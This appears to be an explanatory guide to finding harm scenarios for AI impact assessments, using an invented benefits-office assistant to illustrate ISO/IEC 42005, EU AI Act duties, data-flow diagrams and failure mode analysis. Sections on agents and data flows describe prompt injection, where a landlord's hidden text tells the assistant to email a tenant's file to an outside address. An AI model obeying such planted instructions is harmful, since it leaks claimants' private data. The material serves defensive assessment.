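# Finding AI harm scenarios with failure mode analysis, data-flow review, threat modelling and red teaming

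## Harm scenarios and their place in an AI impact assessment

An AI impact assessment is a documented examination of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. Organisations usually begin one before they put a system into use, and part of the work is to list the ways the system could hurt people. Assessors commonly use four techniques to find them: failure mode analysis, data-flow review, threat modelling and red teaming. The techniques developed in separate fields (reliability engineering, privacy, software security and military planning respectively), and an assessor trained in one may never have used the others.

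Each entry on the list is a harm scenario, a specific account of how a system could hurt someone. It includes the cause, the chain of events, the people affected and how badly they are affected.

### What a harm scenario contains

An entry that reads only "bias" is too vague to use. It names a kind of harm but leaves out which people get a worse result, at which step and why, so nobody can test for it or decide what to change. Suppose that a benefits office plans to introduce an AI assistant that reads the documents claimants upload, looks up their records and drafts a recommendation for the caseworker who decides the claim. (The office and the assistant are invented.) Rewritten as a scenario for this system, the entry could look like this:

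| Field | What it records | "Bias", rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The condition or event that starts the chain | The assistant treats the latest weekly payslip as typical and converts it into a monthly income |
| Chain of events | The steps from the cause to the injury, in order | A cleaner on variable hours uploads payslips for €180, €310, €190 and €420. The assistant multiplies the last one by 52, divides by 12 and reports €1,820 a month, against a limit of €1,400. It drafts a refusal and the caseworker signs it |
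| People affected | Who gets hurt, including people who never use the system, and roughly how many | Claimants with irregular pay, about one in twelve at this office, and their children |
| Consequence | The injury, its severity and how far anyone can undo it | Ten weeks without support until an appeal succeeds; rent arrears and possibly eviction |
| Existing safeguards | What already stands in the way, and why it might not hold | The caseworker reviews every draft but sees only the monthly total. Claimants can appeal, if they understand the letter |

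The four payslips average €275 a week, or about €1,192 a month, so the cleaner qualifies. The office can check this scenario in an afternoon by giving the assistant irregular payslips, and the safeguards field already points to a fix, which is to show caseworkers the calculation. "Bias" could equally have meant that the assistant misreads documents in a minority language. That scenario needs its own entry because it harms different people and has a different remedy.

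How much detail to include is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable rule is to split a scenario only when two versions of it would need different remedies. There is no official form to follow. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the final draft of the international standard on AI impact assessment defines "harm scenario".

### Where the search falls in an assessment

That standard is ISO/IEC 42005:2025, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It offers guidance and imposes no legal duty. In its summary, ISO recommends the standard to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, whatever its size or sector. The final draft of January 2025 defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process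 in which such an organisation considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

The standard has two main parts. Clause 5 covers the assessment process: when to assess, how widely, who is responsible, who approves the result and how to keep it under review. Clause 6 covers the assessment document. The assessor first describes the system, including its purpose and its intended and unintended uses (6.3), then the data (6.4), the algorithms and models (6.5), the deployment environment (6.6) and the interested parties (6.7). The assessor then sets out the actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts (6.8) and the measures to address them (6.9). Scenario discovery is how the assessor identifies the impacts for clause 6.8. It depends on the earlier descriptions, and its quality limits how good the measures in 6.9 can be.

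Clause 6.8 separates benefits and harms (6.8.2) from "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse" (6.8.3). The first takes up about three pages and the second less than one. One annex contains a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and another contains a template. In the final draft, the template has one heading for recording the impact of a failure and another for the impact of misuse, but no heading in the table of contents names a technique for finding failures or misuse.

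The template's headings also have no obvious place for some attacks by outsiders. The final draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A stranger who hides instructions for the assistant in a document is not an intended user, so a team that followed the template literally might leave this attack out unless it thought to record it as a failure. Other harms involve neither failure nor misuse and belong under 6.8.2. It is safer to collect scenarios before sorting them under the headings.

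The list also goes out of date. The final draft advises organisations to consider reassessment when the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance, its operating environment or the applicable law changes, and to complete the reassessment before they implement the change. For the benefits office, a new version of the underlying language model would count, even if caseworkers' screens stayed the same.

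The draft also lets organisations use a brief assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one. One-word entries could do the most damage at this stage, because a form that contains only "bias: low" gives nobody a reason to look further.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides the work between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. In the example, a software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

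Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and evaluate the risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article ties the required measures only to the risks from intended use. But Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes mitigation as covering foreseeable misuse too, and a careful provider would read the two together.

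Article 3 defines misuse more broadly than the draft standard does. It covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not the person is an intended user, and it adds interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The stranger with the doctored document fits this definition more easily, although a lawyer could dispute whether planting text counts as "use" of the assistant.

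Article 9 is also limited, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. If the benefits office closes its telephone line because it now has an assistant, some claimants will lose their only way of asking for help, and the software company can do little about that.

Harms of this kind fit more naturally under Article 27, which requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. It must also identify the categories of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must report the results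 to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

This list has counterparts for three fields of a harm scenario: the people affected, the consequence and the safeguards. It omits the cause and the chain of events, though a deployer probably could not identify *specific* risks without working them out.

Whether the duties apply to a benefits-office system depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. The invented assistant drafts such recommendations, so it is high-risk. A system that only summarises medical reports can be exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But this exemption is a poor guide to where harm can occur, because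 if the case handler is too busy to open the report, a summary that omits a diagnosis can lead to a wrongful refusal just as a bad recommendation can.

At the end of 2026, neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applies. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as those listed in Annex I. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that introduced its assistant in early 2027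 and left the design alone could therefore wait more than three years before complying.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but following ISO/IEC 42005 does not create that presumption.

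The Omnibus also changed how the fundamental rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, an older duty under EU privacy law that already applies. The amended Article 27, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a deployer cross-refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where that assessment already meets an obligation. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), accepts cross-references, which ECNL had recommended, but notes that data protection assessments do not in practice cover fundamental rights comprehensively. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from European Digital Rights (EDRi), warns that the provision could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. An assessor looking mainly for leaks would miss the payslip scenario, for example, because no document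 in it reaches the wrong person.

### Harm, hazard, failure, threat, vulnerability and risk

People often use these six words loosely, and an assessment that confuses them is hard to check. *Harm* is the injury, such as ten weeks without income. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The way the assistant reads payslips is a hazard from the day the office installs it. A workload that leaves a caseworker four minutes for each draft is also a hazard.

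A *failure* occurs when part of the system does not do its job. The European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 interpret the related legal term "malfunction" broadly, to include any function that does not perform as intended and any shortfall from the performance stated in the technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime. Failure can occur without harm, and vice versa. For example, an outage at three in the morning may hurt nobody, but closing the telephone line hurts people even when every part of the assistant works.

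A *threat* is a person or group that might cause harm on purpose, such as a fraudster who wants claimants' bank details. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat could exploit. For example, the assistant has a vulnerability if it cannot reliably distinguish the contents of an uploaded document from the office's instructions, even if no fraudster ever notices it.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A harm scenario includes the severity but not the probability, so it is not yet a statement of risk. Leaving the probability out is useful in practice because probabilities for a new system are mostly guesses, and a team that has to supply one with each idea may drop the ideas it has no number for.

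### Agents and the ways people attack them

The invented assistant is an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in steps and acts by calling tools. A *tool* is a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do. The assistant can mislead a caseworker even if it can only read files, and if it can also send email, it can send one claimant's medical report to another claimant.

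A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, such as advice on forging a payslip. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that the model follows as an instruction. The main difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be innocent in a prompt injection. For example, a caseworker might open a tenancy agreement without seeing a line of white text in which the landlord tells the assistant to email the tenant's file to an outside address.

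If the assistant sends that email, the result is *tool abuse*, which means getting an agent to use its tools in ways its operator did not authorise. A jailbreak can also lead to tool abuse.

### Four questions

Each technique starts from a different question about the system. In failure mode analysis, a team takes the parts or steps one at a time and asks how each could fail. When it examines the step that calculates income, it might find a failure such as the payslip error. In data-flow review, an assessor asks where the data goes. An assessor who follows a medical report through the system may find a copy in a supplier's logs, where no one at the benefits office expected it.

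In threat modelling, a team asks who would attack the system and how. One that considered landlords, former partners and fraudsters in turn would have a fair chance of thinking of the doctored tenancy agreement. Red teamers would try the attack by uploading the agreement and seeing whether the email goes out. They need a working version of the assistant, whereas a team can start on the other three techniques with only an accurate description of the system.

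## Describing the system to be analysed

If the system description omits a supplier or tool, the team will probably overlook the harms that come from it, whichever technique they use. Before starting, the team should therefore write down the system's purpose and operating conditions, its components and their suppliers, its data, its tools and their permissions, its users, and the people it affects who never use it.

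### Operating conditions

Operating conditions are the circumstances in which a system is supposed to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so the maker needs to say which roads and weather a safety claim covers.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the idea to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk as a whole, so each intended use needs its own assessment. Aviation authorities already work this way, since they certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

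Khlaaf's list of things to record includes the application area, the points where outsiders can reach the system, the protected characteristics of the people affected (such as age, disability and language) and the assets to protect. The list is most detailed about people. Khlaaf distinguishes the end user from the person whose data the system processes, and includes the purpose of any human reviewer, such as correcting errors, being accountable or slowing the process down. If a benefits office has never decided whether caseworkers should recalculate a claimant's income or only read the draft, its description is incomplete, and it may also have found a harm scenario.

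A carmaker can prevent its software from engaging on an unsuitable road, but an office cannot control what the public emails to it. The description should therefore also cover how the system handles input outside its operating conditions, such as a handwritten form.

### The benefits-office assistant

The invented benefits office belongs to a city, and the software company built the assistant on an outside provider's language model. The assistant (1) reads applications and attachments that arrive by email, (2) looks up case records, (3) drafts a decision and a letter for a caseworker to approve, and (4) sends the letter with an email tool. It logs everything it does.

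| Heading | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help caseworkers decide claims for income support faster. The caseworker makes the decision |
| Operating conditions | Typed or clearly scanned documents in the city's main language, one household per application. Caseworkers have about four minutes for each draft |
| Components and suppliers | The assistant software, from the software company. The language model, which runs on the model provider's servers. The mailbox and the case-record database, which the office runs itself |
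| Data | Payslips, tenancy agreements, medical reports, bank details, past case records, and the log |
| Tools and permissions | Record lookup, which can open every case record in the office. Email, which can send any text or file to any address |
| Users | Caseworkers, and the IT staff who read the log |
| People affected who never use it | Claimants and their children; landlords, employers and doctors whom the documents name; people who cannot apply by email |

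The row on tools and permissions needs the most care. The office intends the assistant to open only the applicant's record and to send a letter only after a caseworker approves it, but the software enforces neither limit. An assessor who copied this row from the office's procedure manual would record the intended limits, so it is better to ask for the account settings and record what the assistant *could* do.

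### Drawing the data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Assessors apply two checklists to such diagrams, STRIDE for security threats and LINDDUN for privacy threats. There is no standard specification, according to Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, but all styles share four element types. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) defines them as follows:

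- An *external entity* is a source or destination of data outside the system, such as a person or any code outside your control.
- A *process* transforms data. Any running code can count as one.
- A *data store* holds data, as a file or database does.
- A *data flow* connects the other elements.

Most assessors add *trust boundaries*, lines where data or requests pass between zones with different privileges. These boundaries mark where an attacker might get in, although *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021) notes that they are not physical parts of the system.

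The easiest way to draw the diagram is to follow one application from arrival to reply. The assessor adds a process wherever something changes the data, a store wherever the data is kept, and a boundary wherever the data reaches someone with different rights. For the benefits office, this gives four processes (read, look up, draft and send), three stores (the mailbox, the case records and the log) and four external entities (senders, recipients, caseworkers and the model provider). Senders and recipients are separate because a letter about one person can reach another.

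The model provider is an external entity because the office controls neither the language model's code nor the servers it runs on. The model looks like a process because it is running code, but drawing it as one of the office's own processes would hide that the text of every application is sent outside the office.

Five trust boundaries separate the assistant from the public, the model provider, the caseworkers, the tools and the log. The tools are "look up" and "send", and the case records sit behind the same boundary as the tools.

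| Flow | From and to | What passes | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sender to mailbox | Application and attachments | Public |
| 2 | Mailbox to read | The same | None |
| 3 | Read to look up | Name and case number | Tools |
| 4 | Case records to look up | The case record | None |
| 5 | Look up to draft | The case record | Tools |
| 6 | Draft to caseworker | Draft decision and letter | Caseworkers |
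| 7 | Caseworker to send | Approved letter | Caseworkers, tools |
| 8 | Send to recipient | Letter | Public |
| 9 | Read and draft to model provider | Instructions, documents and case record | Provider |
| 10 | Model provider to read and draft | Replies, including requests to use a tool | Provider |
| 11 | All four processes to log | Copies of everything above | Log |
| 12 | Read or draft to send | Any text or file, for any address | Tools |

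The log has its own boundary because it contains copies of case records, which the IT staff who read the log have no right to open. Flow 12 is the only one the office did not intend. It exists because the email tool accepts requests from the assistant without checking for an approval. A landlord's hidden instruction could get a tenant's file sent to an outside address through this flow.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what attacker-controlled data crosses each boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. For flow 12, the attacker controls the text of the tenancy agreement, which can shape the model's reply. The privileged operation is sending an email in the city's name. The component in between is the code that turns the reply into a tool call, so the missing check belongs there.

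Real diagrams are often larger. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks records and writes market reports. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities.

### How the scope limits what the team can find

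An assessor can examine the training data, the model, the product or its use, and each choice excludes some harms in advance. An assessor might learn from the training data that the model saw few documents in a minority language. Tests of the model alone could reveal that it treats the latest payslip as typical, or that it follows instructions hidden in a document. Neither examination would reveal flow 12, because the email tool is part of the product. An assessor who examined the whole product in a laboratory would still not know that caseworkers have four minutes for each draft or that the office plans to close its telephone line.

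Zhang and colleagues show how much a narrow scope can miss. They note that earlier researchers had studied an agent's model, third-party add-ons or outward behaviour, and had assumed that the code in between was correct. They collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of a single agent program, OpenClaw. An agent can be unsafe even when each component is sound. For instance, the model may refuse a dangerous request, but the code that reads its reply may strip out the refusal. Zhang and colleagues examined the code without running it, so they left out attacks that overload a system, which show up only when it runs.

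An impact assessment needs the widest of these scopes, the use, because that is where people get hurt. The office probably cannot inspect the provider's training data. It should record that nobody has examined this data, so that a later reader does not assume it was checked and found to have no problems, and ask the provider what it has tested.

### Whether the diagrams help

Drawing a diagram takes time, and experiments give mixed evidence on whether it helps. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to distinguish real threats to a system from fabricated ones in a list. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, the data-flow diagram had no significant effect on their accuracy, although they rated it as more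 useful. In the conference slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka (2025) reports that performance with and without the diagram was statistically equivalent. Equivalence is a stronger result than no significant difference, because it means any effect was probably too small to matter by the test's margin.

A further experiment added advice from a language model. In Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, the plan and a pilot appear together. The pilot split 41 master's students into four groups after four and a half hours of training. Every student read two scenarios, one about updating a code repository and one about deploying software on a cloud platform, and judged five real and five bogus threats for each. The groups' averages were:

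| Material besides the text | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Data-flow diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students with both aids accepted most of the threats they read, real or not. All the students with ChatGPT accepted its first answer. They used GPT-3.5, so their false alarms are weak evidence of how good a current model's advice would be. The groups with a diagram accepted fewer real threats than those without one, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Mbaka and Tuma do not treat this as a major difference, which seems right for groups of about ten. In the full experiment, according to Mbaka, having some extra material was no better than having none, and adding more did not help.

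Schneider and colleagues got the opposite result on a different task. They asked 24 master's students factual questions about the security of two similar applications, such as which services connect to each other and whether the connections use encryption. Each student had the source code for both applications and a diagram for only one. The average score was 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without (p = 0.0025). The diagrams had notes on security mechanisms and links to the relevant code, so students could read some of the answers directly from them.

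These results are compatible. A diagram helps people find facts in a large system, but in the pilot each threat came with a written description, its assumptions and the affected component, so a diagram could add little. None of these experiments tested whether drawing a diagram helps a team discover threats, which is its purpose in an impact assessment. The case for drawing one is mainly practical, because it gives the team a list of flows to go through and exposes disagreements about how the system works. A reviewer who checks the finished list of threats probably needs well-written scenarios more than a diagram.

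### What the diagrams leave out

Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006) warned in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* that a hand-drawn diagram may not include every entry point in the finished software. For example, flow 1 would be incomplete if the benefits office had an old web form that still forwarded messages to the mailbox.

Even an accurate data-flow diagram shows little about the people in it. Flow 6 would look the same if a caseworker had four minutes for a draft instead of forty, if approving took one click while rejecting required a written explanation, or if managers ranked caseworkers by the number of claims they close. Each of these conditions would make the caseworker more likely to sign the mistaken refusal in the payslip scenario. The diagram also omits the closed telephone line, because no data flows through it any more. The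 control structure used in STPA, a method for finding unsafe decisions, can represent more of these conditions, but an assessor with only a data-flow diagram should write the workload and incentives beside the flows they affect.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modelling methods for AI systems to the small company's diagram. None of the methods identified supply-chain weaknesses or the risk of giving the AI components too much freedom to act. The researchers attribute the missed supply-chain weaknesses partly to the methods' lack of symbols for third-party parts such as software libraries. They recommend that future methods also trace where a flawed output could travel and who is responsible for checking it.

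Agents are harder to diagram because they choose some of their data flows only while running. Suppose a landlord named in a tenancy agreement also receives benefits. The assistant might look up the landlord's record to check the address and then quote from it in the tenant's letter, creating a flow that nobody designed. The assessor can partly allow for this by drawing every flow that the permissions make possible, as with flow 12, but for an agent with many tools the diagram soon becomes unreadable. Once the assistant is in service, the office can also compare its log with the diagram. A tool call that matches no flow means either the diagram needs another arrow or something has gone wrong.

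## Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes a system one part or step at a time, lists the ways each can fail to do its job, called *failure modes*, and scores every failure mode to decide what to fix first. The US armed forces formalised the method in 1949 in a procedure called MIL-P-1629, and NASA later relied on it, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). Ford took it into the car industry in the 1970s, as *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) recounts. Hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, and much of the evidence on how well it works comes from them.

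An FMEA can cover a design, with rows for the components, or a process, with rows for the steps. The benefits office should choose the process version, because that version has to include the caseworker. Four of the five steps are the processes in the data-flow diagram (read, look up, draft and send), and the fifth is the caseworker's approval.

### The six steps

The team needs people who know different parts of the work. At the benefits office, a caseworker, an engineer from the software company and someone who handles appeals would be a good start. They then work through six steps:

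1. *List the functions.* The team writes down what each step is supposed to do, precisely enough to tell whether it has happened. "Convert the payslips into an average monthly income" is better than "process payslips".
2. *Name the failure modes.* For each function, the team lists the ways it could go wrong, with their causes and effects.
3. *Rate severity.* A rating of 1 means that nobody would notice the effect, and 10 means that it could kill someone.
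4. *Rate occurrence.* A rating of 1 means that the failure almost never happens, and 10 means that it happens all the time.
5. *Rate difficulty of detection.* A rating of 1 means that someone will almost certainly catch the failure in time, and 10 means that nobody will.
6. *Compute the score and act.* The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN = S × O × D), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. It starts with the highest scores, gives each remedy to a named person with a deadline, and rates the failure again afterwards.

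The second step depends most on imagination. Five prompts make it more systematic, and the team applies all five to every function:

| Prompt | Function: work out monthly income | Function: send the approved letter |
|---|---|---|
| No function | A blurred scan produces no figure | No letter leaves the office |
| Partial | The assistant uses one payslip out of four | The letter leaves without the appeal form |
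| Excessive | The assistant counts a payslip twice because the claimant uploaded it twice | The whole case file goes out with the letter |
| Late | The figure arrives after the month's payment run | The letter leaves a week after the date printed on it |
| Unintended | The assistant adds a lodger's wages to the claimant's | The letter leaves before the caseworker approves it |

The team can then compare its list with a published one. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), for example, lists fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models, grouped by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its input or in the surrounding system. The prompts are better for finding failures specific to the office, but a general list helps with ones nobody on the team has met before, such as a model losing track of text it read earlier.

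Barsalou points out that whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the step under examination. An inflated income figure, for example, is a failure mode of the income calculation and a cause of failure in the draft. Carmakers follow the effects as far as their own plant, the customer's plant and the end user. The office's effects column has to go further, until it reaches a claimant, because most of the people its assistant could hurt never use it.

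### Three failures at the benefits office

Here are three rows from the office's analysis:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out monthly income | The assistant misreads a high weekly payslip as typical and overstates income | Wrongful refusal, and ten weeks without support until an appeal succeeds | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
| Read medical reports | Translation drops a mention of disability | The claimant gets a smaller payment, possibly for years | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
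| Send the approved letter | The email tool times out | The letter arrives a day late | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |

The translation error has the highest severity because it is the hardest to undo. A claimant who is refused knows it and can appeal, but one who is approved for too little may never question the amount.

The occurrence scale runs from 1, for fewer than one claim in 10,000, to 10, for more than one in 20. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses the same end points for a hospital. The payslip error changes a decision only if the latest payslip is unusually high and the true average is under the limit, which the team guesses happens in one claim in 300. The translation error occurs in one claim in 1,000, because one claim in 100 contains a medical report in another language and the assistant drops the disability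 from one in ten of these. The email tool fails for about one letter in 150.

For detection, the office estimates how many failures out of ten would go unnoticed. Caseworkers see only a monthly total, but some know the local employers and query a figure that looks wrong, so the team guesses that caseworkers miss five in ten. For translation errors it guesses nine in ten, because caseworkers cannot read the original. The email tool reports most of its own errors.

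The office would therefore start with the translations. If a bilingual colleague checked each translated report, the detection rating might fall from 9 to 3 and the RPN to 96. Showing caseworkers the income calculation might cut the payslip's detection rating to 2 and its RPN to 84. The severity ratings would stay the same, because better checks only make the harm less likely. To reduce severity, the office would have to change the process, for example by paying provisional support during an appeal.

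### Problems with the score

The RPN is mathematically flawed because it multiplies the 1-to-10 ratings as if they were measured quantities, when they only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. As a result, a rare failure that kills someone (10 × 2 × 5) can get the same RPN of 100 as a constant one that people barely notice (2 × 10 × 5).

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) list other oddities in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and 24 different combinations of ratings give a score of 72. Raising a rating by one point can also have unequal effects on the RPN. With severity written first, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first score and 24 to the second.

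The choice of scale can reverse the order of the results. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a failure scores 10 for detection if it goes unnoticed more than one time in five. The payslip error (five in ten) and the translation error (nine in ten) would both score 10. Their overall scores would become 420 and 320, so the office would start with payslips instead of translations.

Raters using the same scale also disagree. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* analysed lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Individual ratings for 17 of the 34 failure modes differed by more than five points on severity, occurrence or detection. The staff then met and agreed on final scores. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* compared two institutions that give the same whole-body radiation treatment, and linked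 many of the differences in their ratings to differences in how they worked.

Disagreement can therefore be informative. If the manager at the benefits office rates detection of the payslip error at 3 and the caseworker rates it at 9, the manager may be relying on the procedure manual while the caseworker knows that nobody recalculates incomes. An average of 6 would hide the disagreement, so the team should record both ratings and find out who is right.

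### Action priority and other replies

Before 2019, carmakers had a partial remedy in a rule that they attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to Quality Digest (2020). In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with tables of *action priority* (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three ratings in a table and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a High priority, the team must act or justify in writing why the existing measures are enough. For a Medium priority, it should do one or the other, and for a Low priority it need do neither.

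Barsalou condenses the tables into a single matrix, which gives these results for the office's rows and for some combinations with an RPN of 100:

| Failure | S, O, D | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip misread | 7, 6, 5 | 210 | High |
| Translation drops disability | 8, 4, 9 | 288 | High |
| Email tool times out and reports it | 3, 7, 2 | 42 | Low |
| Email tool times out silently | 3, 7, 10 | 210 | Low |
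| Severe, fairly frequent, easy to catch | 10, 5, 2 | 100 | High |
| Moderate, rare, almost impossible to catch | 5, 2, 10 | 100 | Low |
| Severe, rare | 10, 2, 5 | 100 | Medium |
| Trivial, constant | 2, 10, 5 | 100 | Medium |

The action priority tables correct some of the RPN's worst results. A late letter that nobody notices has the same RPN as a wrongful refusal, but the tables give them different priorities (although a letter that never arrived would also deserve a higher severity rating). The tables still give the same priority to the last two rows, the pair that critics use against the RPN, and they depend on the same disputed ratings.

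Action priority can save work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings and found that 3,199 had High priority, whereas 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. The saving disappeared if a team also acted on Medium priorities. Real ratings are not random, so these proportions are weak evidence about any particular organisation. The engineering body SAE also added action priority to its FMEA standard in 2021, but Barsalou notes that it lets users keep the RPN.

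Another response is to keep the RPN but claim less for it. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, compared three ways of checking a patient's treatment plan in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. Experts scored 44 failure modes with no check and then with each check in place. The total risk score fell by 40.3% with checks based on the machine's log files, 34.7% with physical measurements and 8.5% with a second dose calculation. Emert and colleagues present these figures as comparisons against a common baseline, not as probabilities. This approach avoids comparing teams with different scoring habits, but the percentages still come from multiplied ranks. Similarly, the benefits office could say that showing the calculation lowers the payslip score, but not that a drop from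 210 to 84 prevents 60% of the harm.

In an impact assessment, it is safer to sort the rows by severity first and use the other two ratings to decide where to begin. A low score may justify fixing something later, but it is a poor reason to delete a serious harm from the list.

### Whether different teams find the same failures

For finding harm scenarios, the list of failure modes matters more than the scores. In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber reported an experiment in which two hospital teams separately analysed the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

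| Result | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total RPN | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams also disagreed about the five most serious failures. Each missed about two-thirds of what the other found, so a single team's list is probably far from complete. Together they found about 83 different failure modes, which is a good reason to have two small teams work separately and then combine their lists.

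In their 2012 paper, Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' findings with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had foreseen the kind of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The prompt "no function" covers omissions like these, or an application that nobody at the benefits office opens, but people picturing how a task goes wrong can easily forget that it may not happen at all.

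The teams also rated severity and frequency higher than the staff who reported the incidents did. This is weaker evidence against the method, because hospitals do not record every incident and a prospective analysis has to consider what could have happened. Still, Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need information beyond their own experience. The obvious sources for the benefits office are appeals and complaints about decisions made before it began using the assistant.

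Franklin, Shebl and Barber calculated from published healthcare analyses that one analysis takes an average of 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. In a trial in children's hospital care, reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven topics because the participants had no time. An office with few staff may do better to analyse the income calculation and the letter thoroughly than to fill in a form for every function.

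### Malfunction and uneven performance in AI

FMEA is easiest to apply to AI when the AI is one step in a longer process. In the hospital example from Mercolli and colleagues, a machine learning model looks for signs of disease in a scan and physicians then decide on the treatment. In their illustrative ratings, a hardware failure scores 5, unsuitable input scores 30, and a model that can be misled by small changes in the image scores 240 (occurrence 3, severity 8, detection 10). The analysts did not need to know how the model worked, because they could assume it was fragile until someone showed otherwise. This is useful for the benefits office, which cannot inspect the model provider's system.

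Mercolli and colleagues combine the FMEA with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to the events that could produce it. In their tree, a faulty model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss the error. A hospital could therefore compensate for a weak model by strengthening the physicians' review, though they warn against relying on a single barrier. In the benefits office, the corresponding barrier is a caseworker who has four minutes for each draft.

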